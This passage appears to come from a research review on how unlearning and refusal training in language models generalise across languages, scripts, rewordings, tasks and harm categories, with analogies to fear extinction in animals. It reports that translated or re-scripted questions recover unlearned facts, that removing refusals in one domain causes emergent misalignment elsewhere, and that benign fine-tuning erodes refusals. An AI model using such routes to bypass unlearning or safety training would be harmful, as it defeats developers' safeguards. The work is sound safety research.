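| Removal, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU removed all of the measured access in the original language but only 63.5 percent when both the question and the answer were in another language. In the worst language, 75 percent of access remained. A developer who tested only the original language would have judged the three methods almost equally good.

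Removal exceeds 100 percent when the unlearned model gives the correct answer a lower probability than the model that never saw the facts. For example, if the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.30 with learning and fell to 0.08 after unlearning, removal would be 110 percent. The model may be avoiding the correct answer or may have become worse at writing in that language. Such values also distort averages. Excessive suppression in some languages offset weak suppression in others, so gradient difference averaged 110.5 percent removal even though 29 percent of the other languages didn't reach 90 percent.

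The paper states in its text that fewer than 20 percent of the alternative routes close as fully as the original one. By the table's 90 percent standard, this claim holds only for RMU.

For SimNPO and RMU, translating the answer mattered more than translating the question. This resembles the token problem that Ye and colleagues describe, since unlearning a German answer suppresses German words but not their Russian equivalents.

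Unlearning often failed in different languages from those where refusals fail. After RMU, residual access to the facts was highest in Russian for 27 of 70 models and in English for 10. Both are among the languages with the most digital text. Skow and colleagues counted only languages in which the model had clearly learned the facts, which excludes many languages that models handle poorly.

### Script and sentence structure

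People write Hindi in both its native script and Latin letters, so it can be used to test whether unlearning spreads across scripts within one language. In one example, a model unlearned which genre a fictional author writes in. The training questions were in romanized Hindi and the answers in native script. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in romanized Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in native script.

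Suppressing the answer words can't explain this result, because the answer was the same in both cases. The forgetting must also depend on the form of the question.

The fuller experiment covered 318 facts and unlearned them in each script. Using the same script for training and testing reduced the answer's probability by an extra factor of about 400 with SimNPO and almost 4,000 with RMU. Those factors may be inflated, because every run lasted 100 updates instead of stopping at the same level of forgetting. Training may have continued long after the model had forgotten the answer in the script it trained on.

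Skow and colleagues also compared English rewordings after unlearning with SimNPO. For each pair of rewording types, they counted how often one gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other. Questions reworded with a different modal verb, such as "can" or "might," did so in 68 percent of comparisons, more than any other type. The figure was 78 percent before unlearning, so these questions already had an advantage, which then shrank. The paper presents them as the rewordings that leave the most access to the unlearned information.

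After unlearning, these win rates fell by 5 and 7 points for the two types that replaced words with synonyms, and rose by 4 to 7 points for all five types that changed a question's structure, such as its word order or the arrangement of its clauses. Forgetting therefore seems to carry over better when a question's words are replaced than when its structure changes. The evidence is limited because some types applied to fewer than 30 questions, but Klerings and colleagues found that refusals were similarly vulnerable to changes in grammar.

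### Predicting the spread from hidden states

Unlearning in every language takes a lot of resources, so Skow and colleagues developed COVER, a method for choosing a few languages from which forgetting should spread to the rest. It predicts the spread from harmless questions and the model's hidden states before unlearning.

COVER begins by asking how well the model matches a question to its translation. For question $i$, let $s_i$ be the hidden state in a possible language of unlearning and $t_i$ the hidden state for its translation into another language. The margin is

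$$\delta_i = \cos(s_i, t_i) - \max_{j \ne i}\cos(s_i, t_j).$$

Subtracting the similarity to the closest unrelated question is necessary because hidden states for unrelated prompts are often very similar too. Suppose a Spanish question has a similarity of 0.92 to its Russian translation and 0.85 to the nearest other Russian question, a margin of 0.07. If the figures for Hindi are 0.91 and 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. Forgetting in Spanish should then spread more to Russian than to Hindi, even though the two translations are almost equally similar to the Spanish question.

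The program averages the margins over the layers and questions for each pair of languages. It then scores every possible set of source languages $S$ by how well the set covers the remaining languages $T$:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t},$$

where $M_{s \to t}$ is the average margin between a source language and a remaining one. Each remaining language counts only its best match, so adding a source that covers the same languages as another gains little. A second version of COVER also learns from the results of earlier unlearning runs.

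Skow and colleagues tested COVER by teaching models the facts in six languages, unlearning them in three and measuring residual access in the other three. The sets of three languages that COVER chose left 8 to 27 percent less access than the average of all 20 possible sets. For Tiny Aya, residual access fell from 39 to 29 percent on one group of facts. For Llama, it fell only from 49 to 45 percent, and reusing the best set from an earlier group of facts would have lowered it to 37 percent.

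On a different collection of documents, the learned version picked the best of the 20 sets in both training runs, while the version based on similarity alone picked sets that ranked seventh and tenth. With human-translated news articles, COVER reduced residual access by at most 6 percent. Hidden-state similarity therefore helps predict where forgetting will spread, but so far the benefit has been modest and uneven.

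These results also don't show how forgetting changes with distance. Skow and colleagues evaluate COVER by the language sets it chooses and don't plot removal in each language against that language's margin. Such a plot, unlike a ranking of language sets, would show whether forgetting declines exponentially with distance or stops suddenly.

### Language family and language of learning

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether unlearning spreads further between more closely related languages. They taught Qwen2.5 7B the TOFU facts in one of five languages, then had it unlearn the facts about two of TOFU's fictitious authors in each language in turn. A separate program judged whether the model's answers matched the correct ones. The table shows the change in score after unlearning, for questions in the language in which the model had learned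 the facts.

| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Turkish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

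The spread between English and German is far from symmetrical. Unlearning in English lowered scores on facts learned in German by 41 points, while unlearning in German lowered scores on facts learned in English by only 17 points. A single distance between the two languages can't describe both results, so a gradient across languages would need to account for direction.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads most between languages that share both a family and a script. But the largest effect between two languages in their table is from English to Turkish, which share a script but not a family. The evidence that family matters is weaker still. In one of their main comparisons, scores fell by 9 points in Russian and 4 in Chinese, from only 15 and 14, with margins of error of 2 and 5 points.

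They also suggest that forgetting spreads better from languages that are common in the model's training text. English fits this, but unlearning in Chinese, the other such language in the study, had little effect on facts learned in the other four languages.

In the Turkish row, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when it answered English questions in English, yet unlearning in English took 55 points off its Turkish score. In people, by contrast, extinguishing a weak expectation of shock did little to a stronger one. The model may have been able to reach more knowledge through English questions than its English answers showed. When Xiang and colleagues told models to answer in the language of learning instead of the language of the question, scores rose by up to 61 points. Forgetting also tended to spread more between language pairs with larger gains, with a correlation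 of 0.50. Developers could measure this gain before unlearning, although it accounts for only a quarter of the variation in how far forgetting spreads.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) uses the term "access path" for any way of reaching the same information, such as a translation, a different script or an adversarial prompt. After Llama 3 unlearned the TOFU facts in English, it passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed in native-script Hindi. Unlearning in native-script Hindi worked there but did not reliably carry over to the other languages.

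This result and Skow and colleagues' Hindi experiment suggest that forgetting can fail to carry over to another script even when the words stay the same. But Lizzo and Heck's test is a crude measure of spread. A model passes if a statistical test, with a cutoff of $p = 0.1$, can't distinguish its answers from those of a model that never saw the facts. Passing doesn't show how much the model forgot, and a model that had barely known the facts in romanized Hindi would pass easily. Lizzo and Heck also used only one unlearning method for these comparisons and caution that others may behave differently.

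### Wider forgetting and broken output

If forgetting doesn't spread to other languages by itself, a developer can apply unlearning in more languages. Skow and colleagues did this with nine models that had learned the facts in six languages.

| Languages of unlearning | Answers that fully revealed a forgotten fact | Gibberish | Loss of probability on facts to keep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
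| Best set of three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in six languages instead of one cut disclosure by three quarters but made gibberish more than five times as common. The paper also says that unlearning in all the languages does more damage to the facts the model should keep. It does more damage than unlearning in the best set of three, which the researchers chose partly for its low damage, but not more than unlearning in English alone.

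*Between Suppression and Collapse* examines the same trade-off for political narratives. Its evaluation protocol, LENS, uses prompts that differ increasingly from the training examples. A direct prompt might ask why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. An attributed prompt asks the model to explain the reasoning of commentators who make that claim, and a contrastive prompt asks it to compare the claim with another explanation. The most abstract prompts replace the countries' names with letters.

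The researchers trained four models to stop supporting the narrative, using only answers to direct prompts. They did the same for another narrative, in which the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. The table shows how often the models supported each narrative before unlearning (derived from the published figures) and what share of that support unlearning removed.

| Prompt | Ukraine, before | Ukraine, suppression | Ukraine, degraded output | Taiwan, before | Taiwan, suppression | Taiwan, degraded output |
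|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 66% | 0.74 | 14% | 57% | 0.77 | 4% |
| Attributed | 69% | 0.66 | 12% | 55% | 0.68 | 2% |
| Contrastive | 44% | 0.70 | 8% | 29% | 0.58 | 2% |

For the Ukraine narrative, the proportion of supporting answers suppressed was almost the same on contrastive prompts as on direct ones. Such answers fell by 31 points on contrastive prompts and 49 on direct ones, but the models had given fewer of them on contrastive prompts to begin with. Suppression of the Taiwan narrative declined with each step away from the direct prompts. Suppression spread much more widely for these narratives than Paul and colleagues usually found for scientific claims, perhaps because expressing a narrative takes similar words in any answer.

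To keep broken models from passing as successes, the researchers score each saved copy of a model by

$$\text{SCE} = s(1-g)^2,$$

where $s$ is the proportion of supporting answers that disappeared and $g$ is the proportion of all answers that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. If three quarters of the supporting answers disappear and a tenth of all answers are unusable, the score is 0.61. Early in training, the models still repeated the narrative, while late in training they often stopped repeating it only because their answers had fallen apart. The best copies usually came from somewhere in between.

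A model can get a perfect score and still be damaged. One model scored 1.00 on the Taiwan narrative, but its perplexity on answers it should have kept rose from about 2 to 220. Its accuracy on a small sample of MMLU questions fell by only about 1 point. Ye and colleagues saw something similar after rejection tuning, which barely changed scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks but clearly lowered scores on one with open questions. Tests of what a model has kept can therefore depend on question format as much as tests of what it has forgotten do.

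### Whether learning spreads further than unlearning

Skow and colleagues suggest that learning spreads across languages more readily than unlearning, as it seemed to in the human experiments on extinction. Their main figures can't show whether this is true, because they report learning as a gain in probability and unlearning as a percentage of what the model had learned.

Teaching the facts in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language and by an average of 0.09 when both question and answer were in another. Learning therefore spread at about 11 percent of its original strength, while RMU's removal spread at 63 percent. The two percentages are hard to compare, however, because unlearning can only remove what learning added, and learning added little in the other languages.

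Measuring learning and unlearning in the same units gives a fairer comparison. Suppose learning raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.80 in German and 0.20 in Russian. If unlearning in German spread as far as learning had, it would remove the same proportion of each gain. With RMU's average figures, it removes all of the 0.80 in German but only 0.13 of the 0.20 in Russian. The effect in Russian is then 25 percent of the effect in German for learning and 16 percent for unlearning. By this measure, unlearning with RMU or SimNPO spreads less than learning. Unlearning with gradient difference does not spread less on average, but its average includes the languages where it removed too much.

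Skow and colleagues also rank languages by how much they gained from learning and by how much they lost from unlearning. The two rankings agree closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 when only the question changes language. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same measurement of the model after learning. If that measurement is too high for one language by chance, both will look larger.

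The stopping rule could also create part of the difference. The models learned the facts over six passes through the training data, while unlearning ended as soon as removal reached 95 percent in one language. More unlearning might have lowered access further in the other languages. A balanced test would also stop learning early, at a fixed level in the first language, and then compare how far learning and unlearning spread to the other languages.

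How the model acquired the facts may matter more than any general difference between learning and unlearning. In models that had learned the facts in one language, SimNPO removed an average of 82 percent of the access in other languages. In models that had learned them in six languages, unlearning in one left an average of 82 percent of the access in the other five. The two experiments differed in their test languages and some training settings, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a difference in results. Unlearning in one language apparently removes knowledge that spread from that language much more effectively than knowledge the model learned separately in another. Widely reported facts appear in training text in many languages, so the second result is probably the better guide for them.

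## Suppression that spreads to other tasks and topics

Suppression can spread beyond rewordings and translations of a request to inputs that ask for something else, such as a different kind of problem, a neighboring field of biology or another type of harm. If a single measure of distance between tasks determined how far it spread, training on one task would affect that task most, related tasks less and unrelated tasks hardly at all. Because distance is the same in both directions, training on one task would also affect a second task as much as equally strong training on the second would affect the first.

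### Forgetting a skill through random labels

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) ran an early test of whether suppression spreads to other tasks, using Llama 2 7B. Their 21 multiple-choice tasks included science questions, physical common sense, reading comprehension, math and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They kept only the right answer and one wrong answer for each question, so guessing scores 50 percent.

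The model first trained on the correct answers, with at most 1,000 examples per task. It then trained on the same questions, with one of the two answers picked at random in each pass through the data. Both answers are equally likely, so the model fits this data best by no longer preferring the correct one. The experiment tests whether it also loses that preference on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues measure the loss with a forget ratio:

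$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{forget}}}{A_{\text{tuned}} - 0.5}.$$

Here $A_{\text{tuned}}$ is accuracy on new questions after the training on correct answers, and $A_{\text{forget}}$ is accuracy on them after the training on random answers. The ratio is the normalized measure of suppression with a floor of 0.5. Suppose $A_{\text{forget}}$ is 55 percent. If $A_{\text{tuned}}$ was 95 percent, the ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.45, or 0.89, and nearly all the skill is gone. If it was 56 percent, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.06, or 0.17.

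The model learned to answer almost at random on the questions used in training, but its results on new questions varied greatly by task. The table shows accuracy on new questions for some of the tasks, after random-label training with 100 or 1,000 examples.

| Task | Type | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC Easy | Science | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science | 66% | 50% |
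| SciQ | Science | 84% | 76% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 71% | 69% |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 77% | 50% |
| RTE | Entailment | 57% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 61% | 79% |

With 1,000 examples, the model lost its ability to answer the harder ARC questions but not the easier ones. The ability to do entailment tasks was generally easy to remove, yet accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 79 percent. On some tasks, accuracy remained higher than before any fine-tuning, so the random labels had not undone what the model had just learned.

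Zhang and colleagues conclude that using 1,000 examples instead of 100 made little difference. Average accuracy over the 19 tasks they list supports this, falling only from 69 to 65 percent. But eight of those tasks fell to 50 percent with 1,000 examples, and none did with 100. The stopping rule makes this harder to interpret, because training ended after 100 passes or as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50 percent. A task whose accuracy fluctuated had many chances to drop below 50 percent, and a single low score would have ended the run.

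### Training on one task and testing on another

The results across tasks fit a gradient even less well. After training on science questions with random labels, the model still answered other science questions accurately but began answering entailment questions at random. How much the model forgot depended mostly on which task Zhang and colleagues tested, and much less on the training task. On many tasks, it forgot more after random-label training on a different task than after random-label training on the same one.

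They found broadly the same pattern in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and in the much smaller GPT-2. It also appeared when they trained Llama 2 on wrong answers instead of random ones.

Some of the apparent forgetting across tasks could come from the baseline used in the forget ratio. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on an entailment task originally and 90 percent after fine-tuning on it. A copy fine-tuned only on science questions might still score 60 percent on entailment. Against the 90 percent baseline, its forget ratio would be 0.75, although it had forgotten nothing. The paper's description of the method doesn't make clear whether the copies were first trained on the tested task. Comparing each copy with its own accuracy just before training on random labels would avoid the problem.

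The difficulty of a task did not predict how well forgetting spread to new questions. Two other properties did so weakly. Forgetting spread further when the model had been less confident in the right answers, and when the questions' hidden states varied less. The second result could fit a gradient within a task, because questions with similar hidden states are close together and a change to some of them should reach the rest. (The paper's own conclusion contradicts its results on confidence, stating that confidence was not predictive.)

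Neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget. The order in which it learned them was modestly predictive, since it tended to forget the earliest-learned questions last.

### Answers that remain in the hidden states

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost the information or only stopped using it. They trained a linear probe (a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state) to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe was about as accurate after the random-label training as before it, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random.

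This shows that the forgetting was shallow, but not that the model could still work out the answers by itself. The probe was trained on correct labels after the forgetting, so it may use information in a way the model never did.

A stricter test uses a probe trained before the model is changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this test to refusals in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers fine-tuned 138 copies of safety-trained models on harmless data, as a company might do for a customer. In 84 of them, the compliance rate for harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Probes trained on the original models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without adjustment. The copies had lost some of their suppression rather than a skill, but the information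 behind the behavior again remained.

### Smooth curves averaged over many topics

The best evidence for a smooth decline comes from *RippleBench*, which covers topics instead of tasks. It starts from 584 topics in hazardous biology and ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each one. For influenza B, the first ten articles include other flu viruses, other respiratory viruses appear between 50th and 100th place, and articles beyond 500th place are essentially unrelated. When people chose which of two articles was closer to a topic, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time if one article was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance if both were distant.

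With ELM, a method that trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. Gradient difference reduced accuracy at every distance. ELM's curve was nearly the same in four model families, so the shape seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model.

Topics could differ greatly from one another without it showing in these curves, because each point averages more than 2,600 questions about the neighbors of hundreds of topics. An average loss of 10 points could mean that every topic lost 10, or that a quarter of them lost 40 and the rest lost nothing. Distance would be a good guide to the loss for any single topic only in the first case.

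The way *RippleBench* assigns distances also makes the curves less precise. Each method produced one model that had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, rather than a separate model for each of the 584 topics. An article could therefore rank 400th for influenza and third for another unlearned topic, and the benchmark counts it at both distances. Some of the loss that appears far from one target may be close to another. Measuring each article's distance from the nearest unlearned topic would remove this problem.

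For personal information, unlearning can affect related data as strongly as the target. In *PrivUn*, unlearning only 5 percent of the data from a collection of Enron emails kept one kind of attack from recovering more than 1 percent of either the forgotten details or the associated ones. Under another kind of attack, recovery stayed high for both. In each case, the recovery rates for the two sets were nearly the same.

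### Refusals trained on one kind of harm

Some developers want a model to refuse more requests of one kind without changing how it responds to other requests. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, first locate the parts of a model that most affect whether it starts to refuse. They train only those parts in two copies of the model, one to begin its answers to harmful prompts by refusing and the other by agreeing. They then scale the difference between the two copies and add it to the original model, which changes less than 5 percent of its parameters.

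They did this separately for crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content, and tested each edited model on related groups of requests from *SORRY-Bench*. The table shows the percentage of requests that Gemma 3 4B refused. Each of the last five rows shows a model trained on one category, and bold marks results where the training and test categories match.

| Model | Crime requests | Hate requests | Health requests | Legal requests | Sexual requests |
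|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 63.9 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained on crime | **92.8** | 92.5 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on hate | 85.0 | **83.8** | 60.0 | 55.0 | 92.5 |
| Trained on health | 93.9 | 91.2 | **50.0** | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| Trained on legal | 85.6 | 86.2 | 50.0 | **75.0** | 90.0 |
| Trained on sexual | 92.2 | 93.8 | 70.0 | 80.0 | **97.5** |

Training on the same category produced the highest refusal rate only for sexual content. On the normalized measure, suppression averages 0.67 whether or not the categories match. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averages 0.76 when they match and 0.83 when they don't. Some edits were stronger than others and some kinds of request were easier to suppress, but both averages weight every edit and every kind of request equally.

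Individual figures in the table are less reliable. The health results come from about 10 prompts and the legal results from about 20, so a single answer changes the health results by about 10 points and the legal results by about 5.

Related categories do share slightly more of the model's internal components than unrelated ones, but every pair of categories shares many. For each category, Kasliwal and colleagues selected the 20 percent of eligible components in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to refusals. Of the components selected for health advice or legal advice, 61 percent were selected for both. The lowest figure for any pair was 54 percent, for hate speech and legal advice. Two random selections of the same size would overlap by about 11 percent.

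That small difference doesn't show up in the refusals. Gemma refused 95 percent of the legal requests after training on crime but only 70 percent after training on health advice, even though health advice was the more closely related category as measured by overlap in Llama. Llama's refusal rates for legal requests were too close to 100 percent for a useful comparison.

The edited Gemma models refused between 1 and 11 percent of harmless prompts, so they still distinguished harmful requests from ordinary instructions, although the extra refusals spread to more than one kind of harm. The harmless prompts were general instructions, so the low rates don't show how the models would treat harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

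Broad categories can also overlap, as when a request about drugs concerns both crime and health. To avoid this overlap, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. It reports that the same mechanism produces harmful answers across types of harm. But the categories also differ inside a model. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removed the part of each category's harm signal that it shared with a general one. The remainder could still induce refusals, though the effect's strength varied among the three models tested.

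### Refusals removed in one domain

A medical chatbot may need to answer questions that a general assistant would refuse, so developers sometimes want to remove refusals in one domain. Reversing suppression this way can also affect other domains. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

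Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether removing refusals would have a similar effect without any harmful answers in the training data. They collected refusals from Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and used negative preference optimization to make the models less likely to write them. One copy of each model unlearned refusals about cybersecurity, and another unlearned refusals about physical safety. The table shows scores in seven domains. Higher scores mean more refusals or, for bias and toxicity, fewer biased or toxic answers.

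| Domain tested | Mistral, before | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen, before | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
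| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

The spread was far from symmetrical. Training Mistral to stop refusing cybersecurity requests also eliminated about a third of its safety refusals. Training it to stop its safety refusals eliminated 85 percent of its cybersecurity refusals, but only 61 percent of the safety refusals it targeted.

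Qwen shows an even bigger asymmetry, but the researchers trained its two copies differently. For the safety copy, they first trained a small set of added parameters, as they had for cybersecurity. Qwen then replaced some refusals with code that still amounted to a refusal, such as a function that returned "False" when a user asked about walking off a building. They switched to training the whole model, which may explain part of the wider spread. For both Mistral copies, they trained only the small set of added parameters.

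Most of these scores show lost refusals, which are weaker evidence of misalignment than malicious answers would be. The bias score is stronger evidence. Its questions ask, for example, which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb, without giving any reason to suspect either. A judge found 3.5 percent of Mistral's answers to such questions biased before it unlearned safety refusals and about 60 percent afterward, though it had received no training in this domain.

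To contain the spread, Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other domains to the training data, along with ordinary instructions and answers. Mistral's cybersecurity score recovered from 10 to 69.5, slightly above its original level, but its bias score rose only from 39.5 to 56.5. In Qwen, cybersecurity recovered from 13 to 55 and bias from 62 to 70. Safety refusals stayed low in both models. Because the added refusals came from the domains used in the test, the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a domain the developer overlooked.

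*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to answer harmless prompts it had refused can also make it answer harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ordinary instructions barely changed, from 3.0 percent to 3.5 percent. But the rate was already too low to fall much, so this is limited evidence that the effect was confined to safety.

The same paper tried to predict this spread from how easily the original model's internal representations could be used to separate the fine-tuning prompts from the prompts they were based on. This measure was at its maximum for every set of added keywords, so it couldn't explain why suppression spread much more with some sets than with others.

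### One distance or a susceptibility for each task

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, offer another way to organize such results. They studied the accidental forgetting that happens when a model learns something new. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its original training text. A very simple formula explained more than half of the variation:

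$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document $j$ after training on task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the task's effect and $\beta_j$ is the document's susceptibility. The formula has no term for the distance between the task and the document. Adding two more products of the same form raised the share explained to at least 69 percent. Describing forgetting in the newer OLMo 2 models required more complicated patterns.

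Similarity between a task and a document barely predicted forgetting in OLMo 1B. Jin and Ren found a correlation below 0.1 whether they compared words, internal representations or the parameter changes that training on each would produce. The comparison of parameter changes resembles the measure Lu and colleagues used to approximate how training on one prompt affects another. That approximation may hold for one small training step on one prompt but fail over a whole fine-tuning run.

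Deliberate suppression might behave differently. Susceptibility alone can't explain Mushtaq and colleagues' results. If it could, a model would lose a larger share of its cybersecurity refusals than of its safety refusals, by the same factor whichever domain it was trained on. In Qwen, the share lost was about 12 times as large for cybersecurity as for safety after training on cybersecurity, but the two shares were almost equal after training on safety.

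A formula that combines the two ideas would be

$$S_{ij} = \alpha_i\,\beta_j\,g(d_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the effect on task $j$ of training on task $i$, and $g$ is a gradient that equals 1 at distance zero. If distance is the same in both directions, the strengths and susceptibilities cancel out of the following ratio:

$$g(d_{ij}) = \sqrt{\frac{S_{ij}\,S_{ji}}{S_{ii}\,S_{jj}}}.$$

When $S$ is the share of refusals lost, the gradient between cybersecurity and safety is 0.70 in Mistral and 0.29 in Qwen. In Kasliwal and colleagues' Gemma results, the gradient between crime and hate speech is 1.03, so $S$ does not decline between those two categories.

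A single measure of distance therefore can't rank these results. A ranking also has to account for how susceptible each tested task is to suppression and how strong each training run's effect is. Relatedness still matters in some cases, but measuring how much requires controlling for both factors.

It is not yet known whether the combined formula is right. With two domains, there are four results and four unknowns (three for strength and susceptibility and one for distance), so the formula can fit almost any results. Five categories would give 25 results and 19 unknowns, which is enough to test it. Kasliwal and colleagues' data have the right layout, but the test would need many more than 10 health prompts.

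Developers may be able to estimate susceptibility without knowing what causes it. After fine-tuning OLMo 7B Instruct on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 examples and used results from earlier tasks to predict it for the rest. Their predictions scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, compared with 6 for random guessing. A predictor that learned from the content of the tasks and examples scored 55, so content can help predict forgetting once a predictor has learned which parts of it matter.

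## Suppression that depends on the training setting

A model can also respond differently to the same request in a different setting. The question about the neighbor's lock might arrive in an ordinary chat, under a system prompt for a locksmith's website, or in a template that asks for the answer as computer code. It might also go to an agent, a model that acts through software tools, with a tool that can open the lock. If a developer trains refusals only in chat, the training data doesn't show whether the model should refuse elsewhere. In animals, extinction of a learned response often depends on the setting in which it took place.

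### Renewal

In a standard renewal experiment, a rat in room A learns that a shock follows a tone and begins to freeze at the tone. The experimenter moves the rat to room B and plays the tone without shocks until the freezing stops. When the rat returns to room A, it freezes at the tone again. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, call this ABA renewal and explain that extinction inhibits the original learning instead of erasing it.

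Fear can also return in a third room, C, where the rat has never heard the tone. This is called ABC renewal, and it suggests that fear carries over to new places better than extinction does. Other changes of setting can also bring a response back, such as a change in a virtual environment or in whether a person has had caffeine. A model's refusal would resemble ABC renewal if it worked in chat but failed in agent work, and ABA renewal if it failed when a prompt resembled the text from which the model learned the unwanted behavior.

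One explanation is that the animal infers separate hidden causes for the two phases, such as a dangerous one that produces shocks and a safe one that doesn't. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, model how an animal decides which cause is active:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{observations}) \propto P(\text{cause})\,P(\text{observations} \mid \text{cause}).$$

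With these settings, three shocks raise the expected chance of a shock under the first cause from 0.05 to 0.79. A tone without a shock is then 4.6 times as likely under a new cause (0.95) as under the first (0.21). If the animal infers a new cause, it learns that the new cause is safe and keeps its expectations about the old one.

A less abrupt change should therefore make extinction last longer. Gershman and colleagues had tested this by giving rats three tones paired with shocks and, a day later, 24 more tones. One group received no shocks on the second day, while a second group received them on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The second group received more shocks, but its fear returned less, both after 30 days and after a reminder shock. A third group received as many shocks as the second, but they became more frequent instead of less frequent, and its fear returned much more than the second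 group's.

Song and colleagues' model covers delays and reminders but not changes of room. To explain renewal, it would have to treat the room as another observation, with room A more likely under the dangerous cause. The model also needs several extra assumptions. It predicts which group will freeze more but not how much.

### Renewal within a prompt

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, ran a renewal experiment inside the prompts of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers use a process called attention to draw on earlier tokens. The usual kind, softmax attention, keeps every earlier token and gives more weight to those most similar to what the model is looking for. Error-correcting attention instead keeps a single table of associations, $S$, and updates it with each new pair of a cue $k$ and an outcome $v$:

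$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\,k_t^{\top}\,(v_t - k_t S_{t-1}).$$

The term in parentheses is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. Qiao shows that this rule is identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning. When a cue stops predicting its outcome, the rule overwrites the old association, so none of it should remain to be renewed.

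Qiao first presented a cue with an outcome and one context token, then without the outcome and with a second context token, and finally tested the cue with the first context token again. Renewal, the return of the suppressed response in the first context, averaged 38.8 percent in one-layer softmax models and 43.8 percent in two-layer ones, while 18 of 21 error-correcting models showed none. Qiao subtracted the response to a cue the model had never seen, in case the context token raised responses to all cues.

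The contrast may arise partly because extinction weakened the response so little in the error-correcting models that there was little to recover. In a separate test, extinction removed 94 percent of the response in a one-layer softmax model and only 14 percent in DeltaNet, the basic error-correcting model. The three exceptions were among the models with the strongest extinction, and two of them showed renewal of 62 and 86 percent, above the softmax average.

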